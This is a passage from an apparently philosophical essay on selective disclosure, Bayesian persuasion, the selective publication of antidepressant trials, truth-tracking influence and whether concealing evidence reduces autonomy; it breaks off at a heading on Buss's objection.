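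The adviser can benefit even if the patient is only a little too generous to him. Suppose she suspects him of withholding two unfavourable trials, whichever way the results came out. If the drug works, he reports six successes, she sets two failures against them, and her odds that it works are 1.5⁴ to 1, a probability of 84%. If the drug doesn't work, he reports four successes, she again subtracts two, and she ends up at 69%, as confident as she would have been in a working drug if he had disclosed every trial.

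Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Someone who plays the same game many times, and learns after each round what the silent sender was hiding, may become warier. Patients rarely get such feedback. This one will take the drug once and probably never hear about the other trials. People may be even less sceptical outside the laboratory, where it is often less obvious than in a game that the other party has something to disclose. But they may also think harder when their health is at stake. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence implies.

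### Steering a judge who knows the procedure

Selection can work even on people who are not naive about it. Little (2023) surveys models of persuasion in which the target is fully rational and understands the speaker's strategy, and in some of them the speaker still benefits. The best-known example is *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011).

A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers the two errors equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full outcome honestly, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

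Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty and she convicts only when the chance is at least 50%. With a perfect investigation, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an imperfect investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones.

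Of 100 defendants in the model, 30 are guilty. The investigation points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees this result, she knows that the chance of guilt is exactly 30 out of 60. At 50% she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. So she convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. If the investigation were slightly more accurate, she would have a positive reason to convict, and the prosecutor would lose very few convictions.

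The trick works because the prosecutor loses nothing when the evidence points to innocence. The judge now knows that the remaining 40 defendants are innocent, but she would have acquitted them anyway. Making her certain about them lets him raise her confidence in the other defendants' guilt just enough for her to convict. If she instead set each penalty in proportion to her confidence in the defendant's guilt, and he wanted the highest total penalty, he would gain nothing on average.

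The investigation doesn't make the judge's decisions more accurate either. If she had acquitted everyone without one, she would have decided 70 of the 100 cases correctly. With it, she still decides 70 correctly, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. A perfect investigation would have let her decide all 100 correctly, but the prosecutor had no reason to carry one out.

A real judge would presumably think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, which limits the prosecutor but doesn't stop him. If she required 90% certainty, he could choose an investigation that pointed to guilt for the 30 guilty defendants and about 3 innocent ones, and she would convict 33 people instead of 60. Robertson similarly finds that the prosecutor still benefits when the judge's aversion to wrongful convictions is extreme, as long as he doesn't underestimate it.

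### What depends on naivety

The prosecutor influences the judge by choosing what to investigate, which determines the facts anyone will find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that he can't distort or hide an outcome once he has it, and point out that in the United States the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. They also show that letting him hide outcomes would change nothing, provided the judge knows which investigation he chose and can verify whatever he reports. She would treat silence as bad news, as Milgrom's buyer does.

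This works only if the prosecutor settles on a procedure in advance and sticks to it. Kamenica (2019) says this power of commitment distinguishes the model from earlier ones, including Milgrom's. It is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow give realistic examples, such as a company that runs a public taste test and a school that chooses a coarse grading system. They also apply the model to lobbying groups that choose which studies to fund. A rational listener is harder to steer if the speaker can't commit, so the prosecutor's 60% is the most anyone could achieve with this judge by any form of communication.

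That limit follows from Bayes' rule. A rational person who knows how her evidence reaches her can't expect it to move her in a particular direction. The average of her possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one, must equal her old probability. The judge ends up at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in 40, which averages 30%, her prior. This doesn't hold for the naive patient. She starts at 50%, but her probability that the drug works averages about 86% over all the possible results of the ten trials. It can never fall below 50%, because she never hears bad news.

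The two kinds of influence can be compared directly. Suppose the patient will take the drug only if she is at least 75% sure that it works:

- If the adviser reports all ten trials, she takes it about 22% of the time, because the results are seldom strong enough to convince her.
- If he reports only the favourable ones and she takes them for the whole record, three are enough to convince her, and she takes it about 91% of the time.
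- If she knows exactly how he gets and reports his evidence, he can't do better than 67%. To get that far, he would have to design the research himself, for example a single test that a working drug always passes and a useless one passes a third of the time.

Between 67% and 91%, he needs a patient who doesn't understand the procedure. Up to 67%, he may not need her to be mistaken about anything, because when she is 75% sure after the designed test, the drug works in 75% of such cases.

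The objection that the adviser leaves the patient with unwarranted confidence doesn't apply to the prosecutor, because the judge is exactly as confident as her evidence warrants. If the prosecutor wrongs her, he does so by choosing an inquiry for the verdicts it will produce instead of for what she needs to know. His purpose resembles that of concealment, but it is odd to say that he keeps evidence from her when nobody has it.

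### Antidepressant trials in the journals

Doctors who read about antidepressants in the 1990s and early 2000s were in much the same position as the adviser's patient. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured how misleading the published record was. Unpublished research is usually impossible to count, but Turner and colleagues could identify unpublished trials from the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug, specify the methods beforehand, and later report the results those methods produced.

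Turner and colleagues found 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and researchers had published 37 of these. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that, in the opinion of Turner and colleagues, conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every published trial would have found that 48 out of 51, or 94%, seemed positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

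Selection can also happen inside a single trial, as it did in the 11 trials that changed from unfavourable to favourable. Researchers usually measure several outcomes and name one in advance as the primary outcome. In all 11 trials, the drug had not done significantly better than placebo on that outcome, but the articles highlighted another result as if it had been the primary one. Two articles reported the original outcome as a minor result, and nine left it out.

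The drugs also looked stronger than they were. For each trial, Turner and colleagues calculated an effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by a measure of how much patients' results vary. It averaged 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was 32% too high. For individual drugs the excess ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs still beat placebo when all the trials were counted, so in this respect the doctors were better off than a patient whose adviser recommends a useless drug. But they were wrong about how well the drugs worked, which matters when weighing a modest benefit against side effects.

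Sceptical readers would have found it hard to correct for this. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a later analysis of the same trials, reports that the share with unpublished results ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 60% for sertraline (Zoloft) and 67% for bupropion (Wellbutrin). Discounting every drug by the same amount would therefore have underrated some and overrated others. Statisticians often look for missing studies by checking whether small trials show larger benefits than big ones, but the published antidepressant trials showed no such pattern on visual inspection. Anyone could in principle have compared the journals with the FDA's reviews, but Turner's team had to get paper copies of the reviews for eight of the drugs from colleagues who had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act.

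They could not establish whether companies and researchers had failed to submit disappointing results, journals had rejected them, or both. A company that held back a trial to protect sales would have been concealing evidence, while an editor who rejected it because null results are dull would not, but the doctors would have been misled to the same extent either way.

The record has since improved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 that were not positive (47%). The figure for the older drugs was 11% (4 of 37 trials in the 2022 paper's count, 3 of 36 in the 2008 paper's). The effect size in the journals exceeded the FDA's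 by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The excess disappeared when the researchers compared only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The sample is small and covers efficacy but not safety.

Between the two groups of drugs, medical journals began to require researchers to register trials publicly before enrolling patients, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably played a major role, though lawsuits and bad publicity may have helped, and they complain that the authorities have hardly enforced the law. In the ten-trial example, registration would let everyone know how many trials there were, so they could count a missing result against the drug. Registration doesn't protect against the prosecutor's method, because a company that registers every trial and reports every result still decides which trials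 to run. It can test its drug on the patients most likely to respond, or against too low a dose of a rival drug. Readers who study the design can allow for such choices, but they can't know what a better trial would have found.

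## What makes an influence truth-tracking?

A patient who hears only about a drug's favourable trials may still be correct in believing that it works, but she would have believed the same thing if it didn't. A better influence would make her belief depend on whether the drug works. Philosophers first described this kind of dependence as part of a theory of knowledge, and it needs an addition before it can serve as a test of influence.

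### Sensitivity

In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that knowing something requires that a person would not believe it if it were false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity. Nozick added a second condition, that the person would believe it if it were true, and said that a belief meeting both conditions tracks the truth.

He applied these conditions to the method someone uses to form a belief. In his example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her that he was fine, to spare her, and she would believe them. She still knows that he is well, because looking at him would have shown her if he were ill. If she had only the family's word, her belief would not be sensitive, even if they were telling the truth.

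Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, describe an argument that depends on the same idea. Suppose a man believes that sunlight is extremely dangerous, and then learns that he has a virus that makes people believe this. He has learned nothing new about sunlight, but he should give up the belief because the virus would have produced it whether or not it was true. Similarly, a patient who discovers that her adviser filters results learns nothing new about the drug, but most of her confidence in it was due to the filter.

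People seem to reason this way when the fault is explicit. Plunkett and colleagues asked 173 American adults about a man who learns that one of his beliefs is associated with activity in a certain brain region. Participants thought he should become more confident if that region was associated with true beliefs, and less confident if it was associated with false ones. But they also thought he should become somewhat more confident if he learned only that the region was associated with beliefs on that subject, which is no evidence of whether they are true. In later experiments, people took normal functioning as a sign that a process could be trusted. If they judge advisers the same way, a consultation that seems normal will not prompt a patient to ask what her adviser would have said about a useless drug.

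### A measure of influence

Sensitivity is all or nothing, but influence usually changes only the chance that someone will believe something. A simple measure is how much likelier a person is to end up believing a claim, *p*, when it is true than when it is false:

tracking score = P(she believes *p*, if *p* is true) − P(she believes *p*, if *p* is false).

If an adviser's patients come to believe in 80% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't, his influence scores 70 percentage points, the difference between the two rates. The score would be 100 if the patients were always right, and negative if they were more likely to believe in the drugs that don't work. In the ten-trial example, where belief comes in degrees, the corresponding gap in the patient's confidence is 38 points if the adviser reports every result and 8 if he reports only the favourable ones.

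The score differs from accuracy. In a town where it rains one day in a hundred, a forecaster who predicts dry weather every day is right 99% of the time. His listeners' beliefs still score zero, because he would have said the same before a storm. Someone who never believes any forecast also scores zero, though she is never deceived.

Tracking comes in degrees, and a self-interested influence can score fairly high. The prosecutor who designs his investigation to win convictions gets the judge to convict every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, a difference of 57 percentage points. Without him, she would have acquitted everyone and scored zero. His investigation makes her verdicts depend on the truth, though much less than a perfect investigation, which would have scored 100.

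### Methods that would work for any claim

It is often hard to know what someone would have believed if the facts had been different, but it can be easier to see how powerful a method of persuasion is. In the online post *Hacking humans*, Armstrong (2017) notes that people tend to accept a quiet, rational conversation but condemn keeping someone awake for twenty days while repeating the same message. Armstrong thinks this is partly because the second method is so effective, and an AI might achieve the same effect through conversation alone. When a commenter asked when that would be bad, Armstrong proposed a test: if the AI could convince any human of any belief under certain conditions, the process is unlikely to track the truth.

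The same reasoning applies to human persuaders. If someone could convince a patient that a drug works, and could just as easily convince her that it doesn't, her belief depends on which claim he chose to promote. But lacking this power doesn't prove that a persuader's influence tracks the truth. A flatterer lacks it because he can convince people only of what they want to hear, whether or not it's true. The filtering adviser is limited too, since he needs some favourable results to report, but with enough trials to choose from, he can find them for a useless drug.

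The essayist Scott Alexander draws a similar distinction between methods that favour the side that is right and methods that work for any side. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, he responds to an article by Tim Harford arguing that people mostly resist facts. Alexander calls a method of winning a conflict symmetric if both sides can use it equally well, as with violence. Logical debate is asymmetric, because people with the truth on their side have better arguments. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* quotes his qualification that this holds in ideal conditions, which "may or may not ever happen in real life".

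Debate can even favour the wrong side. Villagers who soak a poisonous root for days before eating it may be unable to say why, and may lose an argument with a clever visitor who thinks it wastes time. If people in such situations regularly give up sound customs that nobody can explain and keep unsound ones that somebody can defend, then debate has a negative tracking score there.

Alexander's distinction concerns methods, regardless of who uses them. The tracking score also depends on who uses the method and when they choose to use it. A method that would work for any claim can therefore score very well if its user applies it only to true claims.

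### The benevolent expert

Suppose another adviser studies each drug thoroughly before discussing it, and is right 95% of the time. If he decides a drug works, he persuades the patient by whatever means is most effective, such as flattery, false urgency or an invented story about a cousin whose life it saved. If he decides it doesn't work, he uses the same tricks to put her off. If the tricks never fail, she believes in 95% of the drugs that work and only 5% of those that don't. That is a tracking score of 90, yet he is plainly manipulating her.

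Her belief tracks the truth only through his judgment, because only he is responding to evidence about the drug. When he is wrong, she is wrong too, and nothing in her own thinking could have caught the mistake, since the invented cousin would be just as persuasive if the drug were useless.

When a patient simply takes an honest doctor's word, her belief also depends on his verdict, but she trusts him because of his training and record, which are evidence that he is likely to be right. If she learned that he had often been wrong, or that the manufacturer was paying him, she could stop trusting him. The story about the cousin doesn't rely on any such evidence, and a stranger with no medical training could have told it just as well.

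Truth-tracking influence therefore has to meet two conditions. The person's resulting beliefs must depend on what is true, and that dependence must come from her own response to evidence, including evidence about whom to trust. A high tracking score shows only that an influence meets the first condition.

The second condition needs to be fairly strict, because a benevolent expert could use evidence itself to trick a patient. Suppose he reads all ten trials, decides what most of them show, and reports only the results that agree with him. He typically reports six successes if the drug works, which makes the patient 92% confident in it, and six failures if it doesn't, which lowers her confidence to 8%. This 84-point gap is more than twice what full disclosure would produce, and she has reasoned about genuine evidence throughout.

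This makes her overconfident. Six successes and four failures justify only 69% confidence, but she doesn't know there are failures to subtract. In about one case in six, most of the trials point the wrong way by chance. She then becomes at least 92% confident of something false, while he withholds results that would have made her doubt it. A high tracking score therefore doesn't guarantee that her level of confidence is justified.

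Her reasoning also cannot lead her to disagree with him, because he has removed anything that might have made her disagree. She is responding to evidence, but her response only passes on his verdict. Her response can satisfy the second condition only if she is able to reach a different conclusion from his when the evidence supports one.

### Influence that tracks reasons

Several philosophers have reached similar views by asking what distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. They usually write about reasons rather than truth, because manipulators change what people do as well as what they believe.

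Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* defines manipulation as a process of influence that fails to track reasons. One of his cases closely resembles the adviser's. A medical researcher needs terminally ill patients for a study, and truthfully tells them that the new drug has worse side effects than their present one but extends life twice as long. He doesn't mention that this means two months instead of one. Many people would prefer one comfortable month to two unpleasant ones. The researcher relies on the patients to reason about what he says, so Gorin concludes that manipulation need not bypass reason.

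Gorin contrasts this with how people typically behave when persuading someone rationally. If a speaker realises halfway through that his argument is unsound, he will usually stop, even if the listener hasn't noticed and is about to agree. He wants her to be convinced for the right reasons, whereas a manipulator wants only the result. If the manipulated person ends up doing something she has good reason to do, Gorin calls it "normative luck".

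The benevolent expert is what Gorin calls a paternalistic manipulator. He wants the patient to take the drug because she has good reason to take it, and he would drop his tricks if he thought they would lead her astray. Gorin agrees that such influence tracks reasons in one respect. But the expert chooses his means only because they work, and they are unconnected to the reasons for taking the drug. Renzo would object that the expert imposes an end on the patient, however good that end is for her.

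Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation entirely by the choice of means. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if he aims to make another person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons there may be for doing so. It doesn't matter whether he cares about her having such reasons. Parents and government planners may care a great deal about that and still choose the most effective method over one that would help people see the reasons. Klenk counts them as manipulative when they do this, though he suspects that parents of young children are often justified.

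This definition covers much of ordinary life. Most sellers, for instance, don't choose their methods to reveal a buyer's reasons. Klenk accepts this breadth because he doesn't think that calling an influence manipulative settles whether it is wrong. His definition alone therefore can't explain what the adviser's patient has to complain about.

Gorin and Klenk look mainly at the influencer's motives, while the tracking conditions concern how the other person's belief comes about. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about it. Klenk thinks she manipulates them. Yet if the voters assess the arguments properly, their belief that the environment needs protection tracks the truth as well as it would if she were sincere. Conversely, a badly informed friend may sincerely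 try to show someone reasons and still leave them with a belief that doesn't track the truth. Motives matter for judging the influencer, but they don't reliably indicate how the other person's belief was formed.

### People who don't respond to evidence

Influence can also fail to track the truth because the person being influenced doesn't respond to evidence. Niker, Felsen and colleagues, in *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, discuss a case by Claudia Blöser and her co-authors. Pat, a 70-year-old man, has believed since his youth that children can flourish only if their parents are married. His son's children are flourishing with unmarried parents, but Pat is unable to reconsider his belief. His beliefs and values fit together, and nobody indoctrinated him.

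Niker and colleagues conclude that an autonomous person must not only check her attitudes against each other but also be able to revise them when experience or testimony gives her reason to. They call this ability evidence-responsiveness. This is a demanding view, and someone who thinks Othello governs himself despite his disastrous mistake may reject it. But it supports the idea that the connection between a person's beliefs and the world matters to her autonomy, not just to her chances of being right.

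Pat's case also shows that disclosure doesn't guarantee tracking. His son could describe the children's progress fully and honestly, and Pat's opinion would still not depend on it. That is hardly the son's fault, because an influencer can make sure that evidence reaches someone and that nothing interferes with her use of it, but that person still has to base her opinion on it.

Some people can't respond to the relevant reasons. Gorin describes Mildred, who has dementia and an infection that needs hospital treatment. Her son can't persuade her to go by explaining the danger. She sometimes mistakes him for her late husband, so he waits until she does, pretends to be his father and asks her to go. He is a benevolent expert of a sort, and he has manipulated her, but he seems to have had no better way to reach her. Gorin makes an exception for people who are decisively unresponsive to the relevant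 reasons, if they have good reason to do what the influencer wants. The exception doesn't cover the adviser's patient, who would have understood the other trials.

### Luck, vivid images and nudges to reason

A belief that is true by luck fails the tracking conditions. If the adviser promotes every drug his employer sells, and this one happens to work, the patient is right, but she would have been just as convinced of a drug that didn't work. A belief can still meet the conditions if the evidence for it was found by luck. If the patient reads a complete list of the trials that someone happened to leave in the waiting room, what she then believes depends on what the trials found.

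Vivid images are harder to assess. Suppose the patient knows that drinking while on the drug carries a one-in-a-hundred risk of liver damage, but gives it no thought. Her doctor shows her a photograph of a damaged liver, and she stops drinking. She learns nothing new about the risk from the photograph. It might have frightened her just as much if the drug were harmless to the liver, so the method seems able to support any conclusion, true or false.

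Gorin allows that an emotion can sometimes enable a person to recognise her reasons, and so function as part of her rational capacities. For Klenk, a striking picture is not manipulative if the influencer chose it because it reveals reasons. Both points support the doctor, but she may be sincere and still choose a picture that overwhelms the patient. A more informative test is how the patient would respond to other facts afterwards. If she would relax on learning that the true risk was one in a million, the photograph has made her concern depend on the size of the risk, which it did not before. If she would remain just as frightened, the doctor has replaced one insensitive attitude with another, even if the new one is safer.

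Neil Levy's "nudges to reason" are a more disputed case. A nudge steers people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any. Critics object that nudges bypass deliberation. In a 2017 essay, Levy replied that some nudges make people more responsive to evidence. His main example, as Niker and colleagues report it, is choosing who delivers a message. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler studied corrections of a myth about President Obama's policies. Whether a correction succeeded with conservatives depended partly on the perceived politics of the news outlet and on whether the report attributed the correction to a liberal, non-partisan or conservative think tank. Someone who wants conservatives to accept a true correction might therefore have a conservative deliver it.

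Levy argues that nudges to reason engage people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. It makes sense to give more weight to sources with a good record, to be wary of people who may wish us harm, and to take particular notice when someone affirms a claim they had an incentive to deny. These habits help people find the truth, so Levy considers them part of reasoning. Keeling replies in *Autonomy, nudging and post-truth politics* that Levy fails to show that nudges to reason respect autonomy. Levy responded in *Nudges to reason: not guilty*.

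Levy is right that a speaker's identity can be evidence. If conservatives would normally refuse to endorse a claim that helped a Democratic president unless it were true, then a conservative's endorsement is evidence for it. But a persuader can select speakers just as the adviser selects trials. If he asks fifty conservative experts and forty-nine refuse, he can still put the fiftieth on television, even if the claim is false. Viewers who don't know about the refusals will give the endorsement far too much weight. Whether a nudge to reason tracks the truth therefore depends on how the persuader found the speaker. Keeling's doubt seems justified if the persuader picked the speaker only for his effect on the audience, but not if the speaker holds views typical of well-informed conservatives and would have refused to endorse a falsehood.

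### Which reasons must an influence track?

For beliefs, the reasons relevant to truth-tracking are evidence, not the practical benefits of believing. Optimism might help a patient recover faster, for example, which would give her a practical reason of a kind to believe that she will recover. An adviser who encouraged optimism only when it would help would be tracking that reason but not the truth, since he would say the same thing to a patient with poor prospects.

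A further question is whether influencers should track the reasons there really are or the reasons they think there are. Under an objective standard for manipulation, like the one Klenk attributes to Hanna's *Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences* (2015), we risk condemning people for honest mistakes. But we can say that an influence failed to track the truth without blaming anyone. Suppose an adviser sincerely misreads the trials and recommends a useless drug, but gives the patient all the results. His opinion is wrong, but she has what she needs to correct it, so his influence may track the truth better than his own judgment does.

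An influence may track the truth about one claim and not another. Gorin's researcher gives his patients a reliable belief about whether the new drug prolongs life, but not about whether the extra time is worth the side effects, which is what they have to decide. Similarly, doctors who relied on medical journals were right that antidepressants outperformed placebo but wrong about the size of the difference. Someone trying to influence others can exploit this by being scrupulous about a claim that matters less. The influence needs to track the truth about the claims on which the person's decision depends.

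### A single act or a source over time?

A true statement can fail to track the truth even when the speaker has withheld nothing. Suppose the only trial came out favourable and the adviser reports it, but he would have kept quiet if it had failed. The patient, who wouldn't have known there was a trial, would then have stayed at 50%. With the same odds as in the earlier example, her average confidence under this policy is 56% if the drug works and 54% if it doesn't. With an adviser who reported the trial either way, the averages would be 52% and 48%. The selective policy halves the gap, from four points to two, even though both advisers say the same thing when the trial is favourable.

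Whether an act tracks the truth therefore depends on the policy behind it, and a policy may cover a long period. In a case Gorin calls Trust Me, a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months' time. To make her believe it, he spends those months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and claims she can easily check. Gorin thinks the man is manipulating her all along. Each piece of advice, taken separately, may meet both tracking conditions, since she assesses it herself and would have noticed if it were bad.

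Her belief that she can rely on him doesn't track the truth, because she would have come to trust him just as much if he had been honest. This belief matters more than the others because it affects how carefully she examines everything he says later. Niker and colleagues use the term "pre-authorization" for giving certain sources easier access to one's decisions. In their experiments, participants judged the same everyday influence, such as a suggestion from a friend or a news clip, to be less undue when it came from someone who shared their worldview, even allowing for how familiar the source was. They suggest that people apply a looser "skeptical filter" to such sources, which saves time if the source is trustworthy but leaves people very vulnerable if it isn't.

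A shared worldview is weak evidence that a source is reliable, and it is easy to fake. A record of accurate advice is better evidence, but the man in Trust Me shows that a patient deceiver can build one too. His friend would be safer if she could also find out what he does when the truth is inconvenient for him, but his two months of good advice may not have included any such occasion.

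## Does concealing contrary evidence reduce autonomy?

The adviser's patient makes up her own mind, so it isn't obvious that he has taken any control away from her. The argument that he has runs from control over one's life, through control over one's beliefs, to the evidence for them:

1. A person is autonomous in a decision only to the extent that her own judgement and values control what she does and, luck aside, what she achieves by it.
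2. They can do so only if she also has control over her beliefs about her options, because she acts on what she believes.
3. Nobody can believe things at will, so her control over her beliefs consists in weighing evidence and testimony for herself.
4. Someone who systematically conceals contrary evidence takes over part of this control, because he settles in advance which way her evidence will point.
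5. Therefore he reduces her autonomy in decisions that depend on the belief.

The conclusion leaves open whether concealment is sometimes justified.

### Anna and Bob

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, defends a similar conclusion with the case of two people discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She accepts the facts but thinks he would be mistaken to draw that conclusion from them, so she deliberately doesn't mention them. Everything she does say is accurate, and Bob wanted to have the discussion. Breakey calls her conduct rational manipulation, which has five conditions:

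1. Persuasive aim: Anna is trying to persuade Bob of a claim.
2. Sincere thesis: she believes that the claim is true and that good reasons support it.
3. Misleading evidence: she knows of true information that she suspects Bob would take as important evidence against the claim.
4. Deliberate suppression: she chooses not to mention it, because she fears that it would mislead him.
5. Innocent expectations: Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave such things out.

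Anna doesn't have to search her memory for everything that might trouble Bob. Burying the facts in the small print counts as suppression, but running out of time to mention them doesn't. The last condition excludes open advocates, because a listener who knows he is hearing one side can look for the other.

The adviser meets these conditions if he sincerely believes in the drug. If he only wants a commission, he does not meet the second condition, though Breakey allows that conduct outside the definition may be wrong for the same reasons. Breakey considers doctors an ambiguous case, because patients expect them to stick to medical science but also to disclose, before asking for consent, whatever a patient would find relevant. Trial results are both scientific and relevant, so the adviser's patient has no reason to expect him to leave any out.

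Breakey gives three reasons why Anna wrongs Bob, all connected with autonomy. One is consent. People who set out to change someone's mind should do it in ways he has agreed to or would agree to. Bob presumably wants to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant, and Anna is withholding some of it. She can't tell him this, because she is more persuasive if he thinks her case is frank and complete. Her method therefore fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", since it works only if Bob doesn't understand it. The test needs care, because a surprise party also works only if the guest doesn't know about it. But most guests are happy to be surprised, whereas few people would be happy to learn that a friend withholds contrary evidence when trying to persuade them.

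Anna also fails to respect Bob's epistemic autonomy. She could give him the facts and argue about what they show, but she does part of his thinking for him without telling him. Breakey finds this more worrying than a catchy jingle or an attractive model in an advertisement. Someone who suspects that a jingle is swaying him can step back and think, but this won't help Bob, because Anna has kept relevant facts from him. His new belief is also fragile, since he will have no answer to those facts if he comes across them later. On a distinction Breakey borrows from David Godden, Anna may have improved Bob's epistemic situation by giving him a true belief, while making him worse off as an epistemic agent.

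Breakey's remaining reason is personal autonomy. Even if Anna reasons much better than Bob, she has no right to run his life. By controlling what he believes, she makes the choices he bases on that belief less his own. She also takes away some of his choice about what to learn, which Breakey considers an important part of how people decide who they are. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defends epistemic paternalism, objects that people often value true beliefs only as a means to something else. Jurors, for example, want a correct verdict. In such cases, he argues, interfering with how people form their beliefs does not threaten their autonomy. Breakey replies that this depends on what the person herself values, and that people do value thinking things through. The reply applies better to Bob than to the patient, who may not want to form her own view of the trials as long as she gets well. If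 so, her complaint would have to be about the decision she based on her belief.

These arguments mostly show that rational manipulation fails to *respect* autonomy, which is different from reducing it. Suppose Anna leaves out the facts about fetal development, but Bob happens to read about them the same evening. She has disrespected him, but he has lost almost nothing. Conversely, someone who takes the wrong dose because of a misprint in a leaflet loses some control, although nobody has disrespected her. To show that concealment reduces autonomy, its critics need a theory of what autonomy is, and not every theory supports them.

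### Endorsing one's motives

By Harry Frankfurt's standard, the patient governs herself, and no false or partial belief could change that as long as she remained at peace with her motives. In *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, Pugh (2020) describes Sheila, who is thirsty and pours herself a glass of clear liquid from the kitchen tap. She has every reason to believe that it is water, but it is contaminated. Her motive and reasoning are sound, but her false belief disconnects what she does from what she is trying to do. Someone who considers only how her motives fit together can't distinguish her from a neighbour whose water is clean.

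Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory, saw that a person's endorsement might itself result from manipulation. He therefore added a condition of procedural independence, which requires that nobody has subverted the person's reflection on her motives. A hypnotist clearly violates this condition, but it is less clear that the adviser does, since he leaves the patient's ability to reflect intact and changes only the information she has. Dworkin could count this as subversion too, but he would need to explain how much information reflection requires. Whether the adviser reduced the patient's autonomy would then depend on that explanation rather than on her endorsement.

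Some philosophers accept that misinformed people govern themselves. *Informed consent autonomy false beliefs and ignorance* argues that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy in her decisions, but that consent to treatment has stricter requirements. On this view, the adviser has invalidated the patient's consent but left her autonomy intact. Invalidating her consent would be enough to condemn him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that medical ethicists widely believe manipulation undermines the validity of consent. But if consent requires information because patients need it to control what happens to their bodies, then consent protects a kind of self-government that involves more than endorsing one's motives.

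### How the motive came about

In John Christman's version of the historical view, a person's desire is autonomous, roughly, if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on its history, provided that nothing distorts her reflection. She need not actually have reflected on it.

This test can detect the adviser's filter. If someone showed the patient the missing trials and explained how the adviser had chosen what to tell her, she would probably disown her wish for the drug, or at least want to decide again with all the results. The nurse's patient, from whom nobody hid anything, might also want to decide again, but she would think she had been unlucky, not that someone had arranged her decision for her.

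However, the patient's reaction may depend on how the treatment turned out rather than on the filter. She may excuse the filter if she has recovered but be furious if she has suffered a serious side effect. We could avoid this by asking how she would react if she did not yet know the outcome. Even then, a very deferential patient might not mind, and by Christman's test she would have lost no autonomy. Perhaps that is correct, since she would have agreed to the filter if the adviser had asked. But if she is deferential because years of slanted advice have taught her never to question doctors, her approval is poor evidence that she governs herself.

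Pugh also objects that the test is hard to apply in a clinic, where a doctor would have to know the history of a patient's desires and guess how she would feel about that history. The test is also too lenient, in Pugh's view, because someone could pass without ever having considered, even unconsciously, a central part of her own character.

### The king and his staff

In *Autonomous Agents*, Mele (1995) imagines a king whose staff control all his information. To add detail, suppose the king wants to relieve hunger in his kingdom. His staff pass on every report of bad harvests in the north, where their relatives live, but no reports of the worse harvests in the south. He sends all the grain north. The king has his own values, endorses his motives and reasons well, and everyone obeys his orders, but his staff decide where the grain goes by choosing which reports he sees.

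Mele calls such a person "informationally cut-off". In the passage Pugh quotes, this means that he has "no control over the success of his efforts to achieve his end" because of the information he has. The case supports the first premise of the argument, since the king has full powers of decision and still doesn't govern. Kinder staff would make little difference. If they shared his aims and steered him towards the places that needed grain most, his efforts would succeed, but only for as long as the staff wanted them to.

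The king's position is extreme, and most people who lack a relevant fact are not cut off as he is. Pugh suggests that ignorance of a fact undermines a person's autonomy if she would fail to achieve her aim in every similar situation in which she was ignorant of it. Suppose a patient agrees to a treatment believing that a rare side effect won't happen to her. If it does, she has merely been unlucky, because in most similar situations the treatment would have gone well. Sheila's case is different because drinking contaminated water would not have helped her in any similar situation.

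If the adviser's drug is useless, his patient is in Sheila's position, because the drug would not have helped her in any similar situation. If the drug works, she will probably get what she wanted, so she has no grounds for complaint under the test. Pugh says only that failing the test is sufficient to undermine autonomy, and allows that other kinds of ignorance, perhaps including ignorance of a procedure's risks, may also do so. The autonomy of a patient misled into taking a drug that works may therefore still be undermined, but this doesn't explain what she has lost.

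### Buss's objection

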